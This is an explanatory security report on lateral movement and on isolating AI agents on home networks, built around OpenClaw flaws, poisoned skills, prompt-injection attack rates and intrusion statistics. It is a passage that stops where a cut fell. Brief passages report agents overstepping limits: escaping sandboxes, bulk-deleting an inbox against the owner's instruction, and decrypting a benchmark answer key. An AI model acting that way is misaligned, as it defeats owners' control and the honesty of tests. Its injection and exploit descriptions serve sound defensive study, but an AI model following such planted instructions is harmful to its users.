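# Lateral movement evidence and the isolation of autonomous agents on home and office networks

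## Lateral movement, agents and isolation: the basic ideas

Lateral movement is the stage of a computer intrusion in which an intruder who already controls one machine uses it to reach and log in to other systems. Corporate security teams have long dealt with it. It now concerns households and small offices too, because people there run AI agents (programs in which a language model operates a computer) on machines that share a network with devices and data they would hate to lose.

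Suppose a homeowner has a spare desktop that runs an agent day and night, writing code and filing the owner's documents. Three other devices use the same router: a laptop that belongs to the owner's employer, a file server that holds family photographs, tax records and backups, and a camera over the front door. The owner has saved the file server's password on the desktop for the agent, along with an access token for the online account that holds the owner's code. An access token is a long string that a service accepts in place of a password. The camera and the file server have the same password.

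If an attacker took control of the desktop, the owner could bear to lose it, since it is a spare. What else would the owner lose?

The question leaves open how the attacker got in and how likely that was. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly divides the risk of running an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage one failure could do. Anthropic's engineers say that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while the possible damage, which isolation is used to limit, grows with every new capability and grant of access.

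### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A *foothold* is the first machine or account that an intruder controls. In the home described above, it is the desktop. If a thief copied only the code token, the foothold would be the online account, and the thief would not have touched any device in the house.

The usual reference for *lateral movement* is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE defines it as "techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". By this definition, an intruder who has discovered the camera has not moved laterally to it until they log in. MITRE adds that intruders may install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the operating system's built-in tools, and that the second method may be stealthier. In the example, the agent logs in to the file server all day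 with the saved password, so an intruder's login from the same desktop with the same password would look much like the agent's.

To *pivot* is to use a controlled machine as a relay to systems that the intruder could not reach directly. A home router normally blocks connections that start on the internet, so a stranger cannot open the camera's login page from outside. The desktop can open it, so an intruder who controls the desktop can too. The intruder could pivot again through the employer's laptop, which also connects to the company's network. MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems lists devices connected to two networks at once as a way to cross between them, and a work laptop at home is a domestic example.

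*Credential reuse* means using one password, key or token to enter further systems, because it is shared or valid in many places. In the home, the file server and the camera share a password, and the code token works from any computer in the world. ATT&CK lists stolen tokens and browser session cookies among the things intruders reuse. A stolen cookie gets past some forms of two-step login because the user has already completed both steps for that session.

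On a *flat network*, any device can open connections to any other, as the desktop can to the camera in this home. Companies often have the same layout on a larger scale. *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement* (Grooten, 2018) says that organisations guard the perimeter well, but that many networks are like open-plan offices on the inside. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a data centre whose servers all sit in one segment. An attacker may be able to reach them using any compromised computer in the organisation as a "jumping-off point".

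The *blast radius* of a foothold is everything that an intruder could read, change or destroy from it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes how to define this exactly with a graph. Each machine, account and data store is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if control of A is enough to get access to B. The blast radius of A is every point that can be reached from A by following one or more arrows.

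In the home, arrows run from the desktop to the file server (saved password), to the camera (same password) and to the code account (token). Another runs from the file server to the work laptop if the owner opens shared files there. An intruder who can alter a file on the server can plant malicious code in it and wait for the owner to open it, a technique MITRE lists as tainting shared content. The laptop is therefore within the desktop's blast radius, even though a list of the desktop's saved logins would not include it. The drawing does not distinguish certain steps from doubtful ones. The arrow to the laptop depends on the owner opening the altered file and on the laptop's defences failing.

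### The agent's loop

In this report, an agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can involve hundreds of rounds.

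The model often runs in a provider's data centre, but a shell command runs on the owner's desktop, with access to its files and the same position on the network. The isolation boundary therefore needs to surround the place where the tool calls run. The loop also feeds whatever a tool returns into the next prompt, including text that strangers wrote. This allows *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

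A boundary may also cover less than its owner thinks. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers, which users connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, must enforce their own limits, so they may be unrestricted even when the sandbox is on.

### What fixes an agent's blast radius

How far damage can spread from an agent's machine depends on the network it can reach, the secrets it can read, and the permissions those secrets grant.

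Network reach is the set of machines and services that a tool call can connect to. For the desktop, that means the file server, the camera, the laptop, the router's settings page and the whole internet.

The secrets include everything the agent's processes can read, whether or not the owner meant the agent to have it. According to *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, the passwords and API keys that agents use are often stored in the device's ordinary file system, commonly in a configuration file named .env, and a tool that the user installs inherits the agent's access to them. If the device is a spare desktop that was once the family computer, the secrets also include any logins still saved in its browser.

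Permissions are what a service lets the holder of a secret do. The file server's password might let the agent read only one folder, or it might let the agent erase the backups. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". According to Anthropic, an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to live systems.

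The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) connects this point to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of the wrong party. An agent acts with its user's privileges, so an attacker who misleads it can cause a wrong action, rather than just the wrong text that a chatbot without tools would produce. The action does more harm if the agent's permissions are broader or last longer than the task requires.

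For an ordinary login, the intruder needs all three. A password for the file server is useless without a route to the server, a route without a password leads only to a login page, and a login with read-only permission cannot be used to erase a backup. But a flaw in the server's software may let an intruder in without any secret, and some devices still have the manufacturer's default password. For the code account, the only route an intruder needs is the internet, which the agent probably needs too, so the token would still work even if the owner cut the desktop off from every other device in the house. The owner therefore needs to decide which factor to cut for each asset separately.

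### Four kinds of boundary

A *virtual machine* (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and enforces permissions. Software called a hypervisor keeps the VM separate from the real machine, the host. A VM mainly limits which secrets an agent can reach, because an agent inside it sees only the files that the owner puts there or shares with it. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a VM-based sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, explains that malicious code would have to break out through the software that runs the VM to reach the owner's other files. Network access is a separate setting, and an agent in a VM with an ordinary connection can usually still open the camera's login page.

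A *container* also restricts the secrets, but it isolates less strongly. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that a container gives each application its own view of the operating system while the host supplies the kernel. The containers on one machine therefore share a kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) is a system that runs every agent job in its own VM. It does not use containers, on the grounds that a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them.

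A *VLAN*, or virtual local network, is one part of a physical network that the owner has divided so that traffic between the parts must pass through a router or firewall. If the desktop is on its own VLAN and a rule blocks connections from there to the rest of the house, the desktop can't reach the laptop or the camera directly. This restricts network reach but does not change the saved secrets or their permissions.

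*Zero trust* is a design in which each request must be authorised by identity, device and policy, and no request is trusted because of its network location. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, puts protection around resources instead of network segments. In CISA's description, an enforcement point in front of the resource holds each request while a decision point checks who is asking, from what device and under what conditions. This limits what a secret alone permits, so a stolen password may be of little use on an unknown device. Zero trust helps less against a hijacked agent on an approved device, because the identity and device checks both pass, leaving only a narrow policy to limit the harm.

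### From human intruders to agents

The case for using intrusion records to protect agents rests on the inference that measures that contain a human intruder after the first foothold will also contain an agent that has come under hostile control or gone wrong by itself. The argument is that both have to work through the same channels. Anthropic's engineers write that agents may be a new kind of software, but they "still read files, open sockets, and spawn processes", so mature containment tools apply to them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise treat AI systems as IT systems, open to many of the same threats, and want organisations to handle them within existing security frameworks. Their guidance also warns that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

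Intrusion data are a weak guide to autonomous agents and home networks because they come mostly from human attackers on company networks. NSA and CISA list missing network segmentation among the ten most common misconfigurations, but they drew that list from large organisations that their teams had tested or had helped to hunt for intruders and respond to incidents. It does not show how common the problem is in homes. Much of ATT&CK also concerns office systems that few households own, such as central tools for installing software on every computer at once.

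Agents also differ from intruders in that they start with some credentials, which an intruder usually has to find. An agent may cross a boundary even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents in a closed test environment reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

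There are still few direct records of this kind. The six agencies illustrate lateral movement among agents with an invented case in a poorly segmented environment. An attacker enters through a scheduling component of a customer-support agent, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The case describes a plausible mechanism but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

Each use of intrusion data for agents therefore needs its own argument. Findings about what a connection or a secret makes possible transfer well from people to agents and from offices to homes, because they do not depend on who uses it. A file server that accepts a password will accept it from a burglar, an agent or the owner. Findings about conduct transfer less readily, because how fast intruders spread, which systems they target and how often they succeed all reflect human habits and company defences. A home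 has fewer machines to spread to, but one person often holds all the passwords, and usually nobody watches the logs.

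## How an agent becomes a foothold

The homeowner's spare desktop becomes a foothold when an outsider gains control of the agent or the software that runs it. The outsider may do this through text the agent reads, a flaw in the agent's software, or a malicious add-on. An agent can also do similar damage without an outsider.

One example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then, for a few days, Moltbot. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* mentions people running it on old laptops and Mac Minis. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), its central program, the gateway, checks logins, stores settings and sends commands to the owner's other connected devices, such as a phone or a second computer. Anyone who takes over the gateway can therefore act on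 those devices too.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection can arrive in any web page, email or file that the agent reads. If the model follows the planted instruction, the attacker can use the agent's tools, usually only until the task ends. But Zavodchik and Ganor (2026) warn in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* that OpenClaw keeps its memory in files, so an instruction that an attacker plants there today could take effect weeks later.

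Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used a Claude agent to sort these reports, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. After this injection, the attacker used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

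Developers measure a model's resistance by attacking it, and the results depend heavily on the number of attempts and the kind of task. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to earlier failures, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that no attack on the earlier Opus 4.6 worked in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When that model operated a graphical desktop, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. With extra safeguards, 57.1% had worked by the 200th.

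Newer models resist these attacks better. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June system card for Claude Fable 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, from July, across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card from September, reports a further improvement against instructions hidden in material that the agent reads.

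The tests differ too much to show a single trend, since one allows 15 attempts and another 200. They measure how often an attack works once it reaches the agent, not how often attacks reach it in ordinary use. An OpenClaw owner chooses which company's model to connect, and a cheaper model may resist attacks less well.

Resistance to hidden instructions also offers little protection when the user enters the harmful instruction. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model's defences are meant to detect instructions that depart from what the user wants, and these instructions came from the user.

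### Flaws in the agent's own software

An attacker who finds a flaw in the gateway can exploit it without manipulating the model. In early 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws that let a website take over an OpenClaw gateway on the visitor's computer.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) disclosed the first on 1 February. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded flaw.) OpenClaw's control page trusted a gateway address supplied in a link and sent its login token there without asking the user. The gateway also failed to check which website a connection came from. An attacker could therefore use the owner's browser as a relay to a gateway that was unreachable from the internet. The text of the advisory on GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that the attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections.

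The stolen token gave the attacker administrator rights, including the right to turn off approval prompts and run commands outside the sandbox. One visit to a malicious page let the attacker run any command on the computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. The fix made OpenClaw ask the user before connecting to a new gateway.

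Oasis Security published the second flaw on 26 February, and TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* uses the nickname "ClawJacked" for it. The gateway trusted any connection from its own computer, including one opened by a web page through the browser. It did not limit password guesses from such connections, and it approved new devices without asking the owner. In the laboratory, a web page could try hundreds of passwords a second, enough to get through a list of common ones in under a second. A successful attacker could command the agent, read its settings and logs, and run commands on connected devices. OpenClaw's developers issued a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours.

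The second attack depended on a guessable password, so a gateway with a long random token would probably have withstood it. Both disclosures describe demonstrations by researchers, and neither reports a victim. But they show that a home router's block on incoming connections was not enough, because in both cases the owner's browser made the connection from inside the network.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. A later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers had fixed every vulnerability that required action by the time they announced the results in September.

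### Gateways open to the internet

Some owners also made the gateway directly reachable from outside. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and Oasis Security both say it accepts only local connections by default. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats the contrary claim that OpenClaw listens on every network connection unless the owner restricts it. Cruz's account of the installation supports Censys and Oasis Security. The owner chooses who can connect, and a browser warning appears when someone first tries to use the control page from elsewhere.

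Cruz found that owners got round the warning because they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. Some switched off a check on the connecting device. Others put a relay program in front of the gateway, which made outside visitors look local and could leave the gateway with no login.

Estimates of the number of exposed gateways range from hundreds to half a million. MITRE (2026) records that one researcher found "hundreds", while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites the half a million from other reports. The figures in between come from Censys, Cruz, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

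| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds | One researcher's search | MITRE |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Search for the title of the control page | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Daily scans of the default port, with distinct instances added up | Cruz |
| February | More than 40,000 | First 24 hours of a dedicated scan | SecurityScorecard |
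| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's later peak, from software fingerprints | CyberDesserts |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys search for software fingerprints on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | About 500,000 | "Live checks", cited second-hand | *ASTELD* |

The last two figures describe almost the same week but differ by a factor of eight. The lower one deserves more trust because CyberDesserts published the exact query. CyberDesserts also infers that exposure fell by about 53% after February, but that estimate compares counts from two companies' scanners. Closing the port also removed an agent from the count without changing what the agent could do.

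An exposed gateway is not necessarily compromised. Censys found that most still required a token, although Cruz showed that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the instances it observed as vulnerable to an attacker running code on them. Attackers were looking for exposed gateways, and Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy who saw the first probes within minutes.

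These counts provide little information about homes. About half of the instances in the March count were on the cloud servers of three Chinese companies, and a scan from the internet would normally miss a gateway behind a home router. An attacker could still reach such a gateway through the two browser flaws.

### Poisoned skills

OpenClaw owners can extend the agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include scripts. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a skill runs with the agent's full authority.

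*ClawHavoc* (2026) describes the security company Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which apparently came from a single campaign. Most looked like useful tools but came with instructions to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and keys. Two others worked as advertised but hid a backdoor that opened during normal use and gave the attacker an interactive command line on the victim's machine. The attacker can then use that machine as a foothold to explore the network.

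By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or just under 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a figure of more than 800 as roughly 20% of the marketplace, which does not fit Koi's total. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. For a time, ClawHub had an unusually high share of malicious skills. A broader survey described in *SKILLLITE* confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills from public registries, or about 0.16%.

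ClawHub responded by adding automated scanning, which helped but still missed some malicious skills. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that the scanners had not blocked, including some with a "pass" verdict. One used an oversized file to evade the scanners. Another fetched data from its publisher every time it ran, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations after any check at installation. *MalSkills* (2026), which tested a different detection method, found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to have security checks.

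### Agents that overstep with no attacker present

Krebs on Security reports that in late February an OpenClaw agent began bulk-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It continued despite the messages she sent from her phone, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. No outsider gained control of anything, but the agent did the same kind of damage an intruder could have done.

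Anthropic adds that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. In one case, a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Similar persistence on a home network could lead an agent to try a saved password on a device its owner never mentioned, even if hostile text and malicious skills were screened out.

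### Approval prompts and automated review

One safeguard is to make the agent ask before it does anything risky. Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

Most of the requests behind the 93% approval rate were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that people approved harmful actions. But someone who approves almost every request can easily approve a harmful one, and many home users cannot judge a shell command. A prompt also protects the user only if it appears before the action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed.

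Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by automating some of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews each command. It catches about 83% of actions in which the agent goes beyond its task and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it does not get tired, it may well do better than a distracted user, but Anthropic gives no comparable catch rate for people. About 17% of overreaching actions still get through, so Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not in place of one. Sandboxing also reduced permission prompts by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox that blocked network access by default.

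### The risk over months of running

A single action by a well-defended agent is unlikely to give an attacker a foothold, but an agent that runs day and night takes many actions. If each hostile text the agent reads has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* texts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, one hostile text a week gives about a 5% chance over a year, and one a day gives about 17% over six months.

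The formula is only a rough guide. For 100 attempts it gives 9.5%, more than the 5 to 6% that Anthropic measured, perhaps because every attempt fails in some test scenarios. The number of attempts, *n*, is a larger source of uncertainty, because an agent that answers email from strangers will meet far more hostile text than one that only sorts its owner's photographs.

A gateway with a software flaw stays open to any capable attacker until the owner installs the fix. An agent that nobody has checked for months may be missing several fixes.

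The owner should therefore expect that someone else may at some point control the agent's machine, and put the important limits where the agent's own login cannot change them. In the first OpenClaw flaw, an attacker could use the token that opened the gateway to switch off its sandbox too. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) notes that a new sandbox in the August release was off by default. A firewall rule on the router, protected by a password that is not stored on the desktop, would stay in force even if an attacker fully controlled the gateway.

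## How fast intruders spread, and what the figures measure

An intruder who takes over the homeowner's desktop still has to find the file server, obtain the password and log in. Until then, someone could save the photographs by unplugging the desktop. Security companies call this interval *breakout time* and measure it from initial access to the first lateral movement. The 2025 figures can help an owner judge whether to rely on noticing an intruder or to have barriers already in place.

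### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, puts the average breakout time in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average covers only "eCrime", or intrusions for profit, and leaves out government spies. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), which uses nearly the same definition, gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes for incidents among ReliaQuest's customers.

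CrowdStrike describes the change since 2024 as a 65% increase in speed, while ReliaQuest describes a 29% drop in time. The two figures are closer than they look, because a 65% increase in speed is a drop of roughly 40% in time. Both companies' averages started at about 48 minutes. The fall in both averages is some evidence that criminals got faster, although a change in the mix of cases could have the same effect.

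The fastest times are less informative than the averages, because each describes a single intrusion. The more intrusions a company examines, the faster its fastest one will tend to be, even if the typical intruder is no quicker. The two fastest times differ by a factor of nine, although the two averages are five minutes apart.

CrowdStrike also reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders used valid logins and approved software. One intrusion can set off several detections, so the share of intrusions without malware may be different. The figure still suggests that antivirus software on a desktop would miss much of what an intruder does there.

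### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminals specialise in gaining a first foothold, which they pass to a second group that carries out the main attack, often with ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 22 seconds between the first group's entry and the hand-off, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. This differs from breakout time because the hand-off can happen before anyone has reached a second machine.

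In 2022 the median hand-off time was more than eight hours. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first group now commonly delivers malware directly for the second instead of selling access on an underground forum. The second group's tools may arrive as part of the original infection, which would explain how a hand-off can take seconds. This pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

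The figure matters for how people respond to small alerts. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware warnings as signs that a second, more serious intrusion is about to start. In the home, the person who tricked the agent may not be the one who later searches the network.

### Time to detection and theft

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder is present before anyone detects them. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. It attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. The median was 122 days in both groups.

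Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of only three days. Differences in the customers studied probably explain part of the gap. Over two thirds of Sophos's cases came from organisations that already paid it to monitor their systems. The median was two days for those cases and five for cases that went to its incident-response team. Monitoring probably helped, but organisations that buy it may also be better defended in other ways.

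These times are far longer than the breakout times. An organisation that takes three days to notice an intruder gains nothing if breakout takes 48 minutes instead of 29.

Sophos also found that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to try to reach Active Directory, the central database of accounts on many company networks. They stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before being detected, so many victims learned of the intruder only after the theft.

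Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) measures the time from first compromise to confirmed theft. The median was two days, but the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less, and 22% took under an hour. A single average would hide this spread, in which the median is 40 times as long as the 72-minute cutoff.

Intruders also favour hours when nobody is working. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. If business hours are 8am to 6pm on weekdays, about 70% of the week lies outside them, so the preference is weaker than the 88% alone would imply.

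### Whose intrusions the companies count

Most of these datasets come from a single company's customers or investigations. For its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon instead pooled incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, in the hope that their different biases would partly cancel out.

| Dataset | Cases | What it measures | Missing or scarce |
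|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | For-profit intrusions in 2025; its summary gives no number | Entry to first move onto another system | Espionage; intrusions it did not observe |
| ReliaQuest | Customer incidents in 2025; its summary gives no number | Entry to lateral movement | Everyone who is not a customer |
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 | Dwell time; entry to hand-off | Intrusions it did not investigate |
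| Sophos | 661 selected cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Dwell time; entry to attempt on Active Directory | Cases with unclear evidence |
| Palo Alto Networks | Over 750 cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | Entry to confirmed theft | Minor incidents; less mature organisations |
| Verizon | Over 31,000 incidents, November 2024 to October 2025 | Methods, victims and data lost | Failed attacks; private individuals |

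The figures cover almost no households. Verizon excludes attacks on individuals, such as a friend's laptop that gets ransomware from a game cheat, unless an organisation also suffered a loss. An intrusion on a home network would therefore count only if it reached something like an employer's laptop. Sophos's data comes closest to covering small offices, since 56% of the organisations it helped had 250 employees or fewer. Sophos also publishes a redacted version of its data, so outsiders can check some of its results.

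Every dataset is also limited to intrusions that were detected, and often to those that somebody considered serious. Palo Alto Networks writes that in each of its cases the customer's own security team had asked for outside help. ASIS International (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day, which produce about 36,000 customer alerts a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. Most leads are presumably harmless, but the filtering could also remove brief intrusions that did not progress.

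A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Verizon puts the random error in its incident figures at no more than 0.7 percentage points, but states that its results may not represent all breaches. It does not know the victim's size in about three quarters of its incidents.

A company's statistics can also change because of what it sells or what it counts. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempted email fraud against businesses, and suspects the cause was its new hourly service, which made small investigations affordable. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that earlier editions of CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the August 2026 edition added automated attacks. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) therefore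 warns against directly comparing that edition's 4% growth in intrusions with the previous year's 27%.

All these companies sell security services, so they benefit from alarming numbers. ReliaQuest sells AI-based security operations, and its press release *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) has the headline "The Only Way to Fight AI Is With AI". The release compares containment "within 4 minutes" using automation with "up to 16 hours" by hand, which looks like a best case against a worst case. Google Cloud (2026) calls the 22-second hand-off the most alarming trend in Mandiant's data, although fewer than one in ten investigations involved a hand-off.

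A company with a commercial interest chooses which figures to put in the headline, and it has a reason to choose the fastest case. Its measurements can still be accurate, and such companies are not always alarmist. Sophos, for example, dismisses much of the talk about AI-driven attacks and found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its 2025 caseload.

### How many footholds spread

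Breakout time is measured only for intrusions in which the intruder moved to another machine. If intruders spread from some of 100 footholds after an average of 29 minutes, the average breakout time is 29 minutes whether they spread from five or 95. The homeowner therefore cannot use the figure to judge how likely a foothold on the desktop is to reach the file server.

That would require the share of all footholds, noticed or not, that spread. The companies' headline figures do not include this share, and the companies could not calculate it from their case files without a count of the footholds that did not spread. Verizon's data, for example, leave out activity that defenders blocked before it did harm.

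The closest figure comes from Sophos, which found that intruders used remote desktop connections inside the victim's network in 66% of cases. These connections let someone operate one computer from another, so the figure suggests lateral movement in about two thirds of the cases, or more, since intruders can also move in other ways. But all of these cases had already required a response team, so the share among all footholds could be much lower.

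Palo Alto Networks reports that 87% of intrusions involved more than one "attack surface", but this figure doesn't measure spread between computers. The surfaces include people, identities, email and networks as well as computers, so a phishing page that tricks an employee into giving up a password could involve both the human and identity surfaces without involving a second computer.

Verizon looks at permissions, using graphs that analysts drew of who could control what inside organisations, much like the blast-radius graph of the home. In 16% of the organisations, an attacker with an ordinary account would have had a chance of about 80% or more of taking over an important administrator account or system. This is an estimate of what the permissions allowed, not a count of how often real intruders succeeded.

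### A worked example of response time

Even among intrusions that do spread, the average does not determine how many a defender can stop. The following numbers are invented. Two offices each suffer ten intrusions, with these breakout times in minutes:

- Office A: 22, 24, 26, 28, 29, 31, 32, 34, 36, 38
- Office B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20, 45, 200

The average is 30 minutes in both. Suppose a response cuts off the first machine completely, and response time is measured from when the intruder enters, so it includes the time needed to notice them. The response then stops every intrusion whose breakout time is longer than the response time.

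| Response after | Stopped in office A | Stopped in office B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 30 minutes | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 60 minutes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In office B, one slow intruder accounts for two thirds of the total time and raises the average, while half the intruders move within five minutes. If office B planned around the average and responded in just under 30 minutes, eight of the ten intruders would already have moved. Office A would benefit greatly from cutting its response time from 30 minutes to 10.

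The average breakout time puts an upper limit on the share of intrusions that a response at a given time could stop. By Markov's inequality, the share of breakout times that are at least *r* minutes long cannot exceed the average divided by *r*. If CrowdStrike's 29 minutes is an arithmetic average, a response after 60 minutes could stop at most 29/60, or 48%, of the intrusions that spread. For a response after 30 minutes the limit is 97%, and for one after 10 minutes the average gives no limit. The true shares could be far lower. With ReliaQuest's average of 34 minutes, a response after 16 hours could stop less than 4%.

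Footholds that never spread can also make a response look better than it is. Suppose office A had 40 of these in addition to its other 10 intruders (the 40 is also an invented figure). With a 60-minute response, it could report that 40 of its 50 intruders never got past the first machine, even though its response stopped none of the 50.

### Barriers and monitoring around an agent

A firewall rule that blocks the desktop from opening connections to the file server works the same way after 27 seconds as after 14 days, even if nobody has noticed the intruder. If the rule covers every route and the intruder cannot change it, its effectiveness does not depend on how fast intruders spread.

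Monitoring works only if a person or program recognises the intrusion and acts before the intruder moves. A homeowner who looks at the logs once a week takes several days to respond, which is too slow for nearly all the breakout times behind these averages. A program that automatically disconnects the desktop would be much faster, but it could mistake the agent's normal work for an intrusion. If it disconnects the agent too often, the owner will be tempted to switch the program off.

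An agent under hostile control could also move faster than the mainly human intruders behind the 2025 figures, because it can issue each command as soon as the last one finishes. That possibility weakens the case for relying on a quick human response, but does not affect a rule that blocks the connection.

Time still matters behind a barrier, since an intruder who stays for two weeks can look for a route the owner forgot or wait for someone to open an altered file. Monitoring can end a long stay and show what the intruder reached, but the logs have to last long enough. Sophos found firewalls that by default kept logs for only seven days, and in some cases 24 hours, while half of the intruders in Mandiant's data had been present for 14 days or more. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond the standard 90 days. At home, the router's logs should go to a device where the desktop's login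 cannot delete them.

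## Flat networks: what one compromised machine can reach

A firewall can block only the traffic that passes through it. In most homes, traffic between two local devices bypasses the router's firewall, so an intruder on the agent's desktop can try to connect to every other device on the network.

### How local devices find and contact each other

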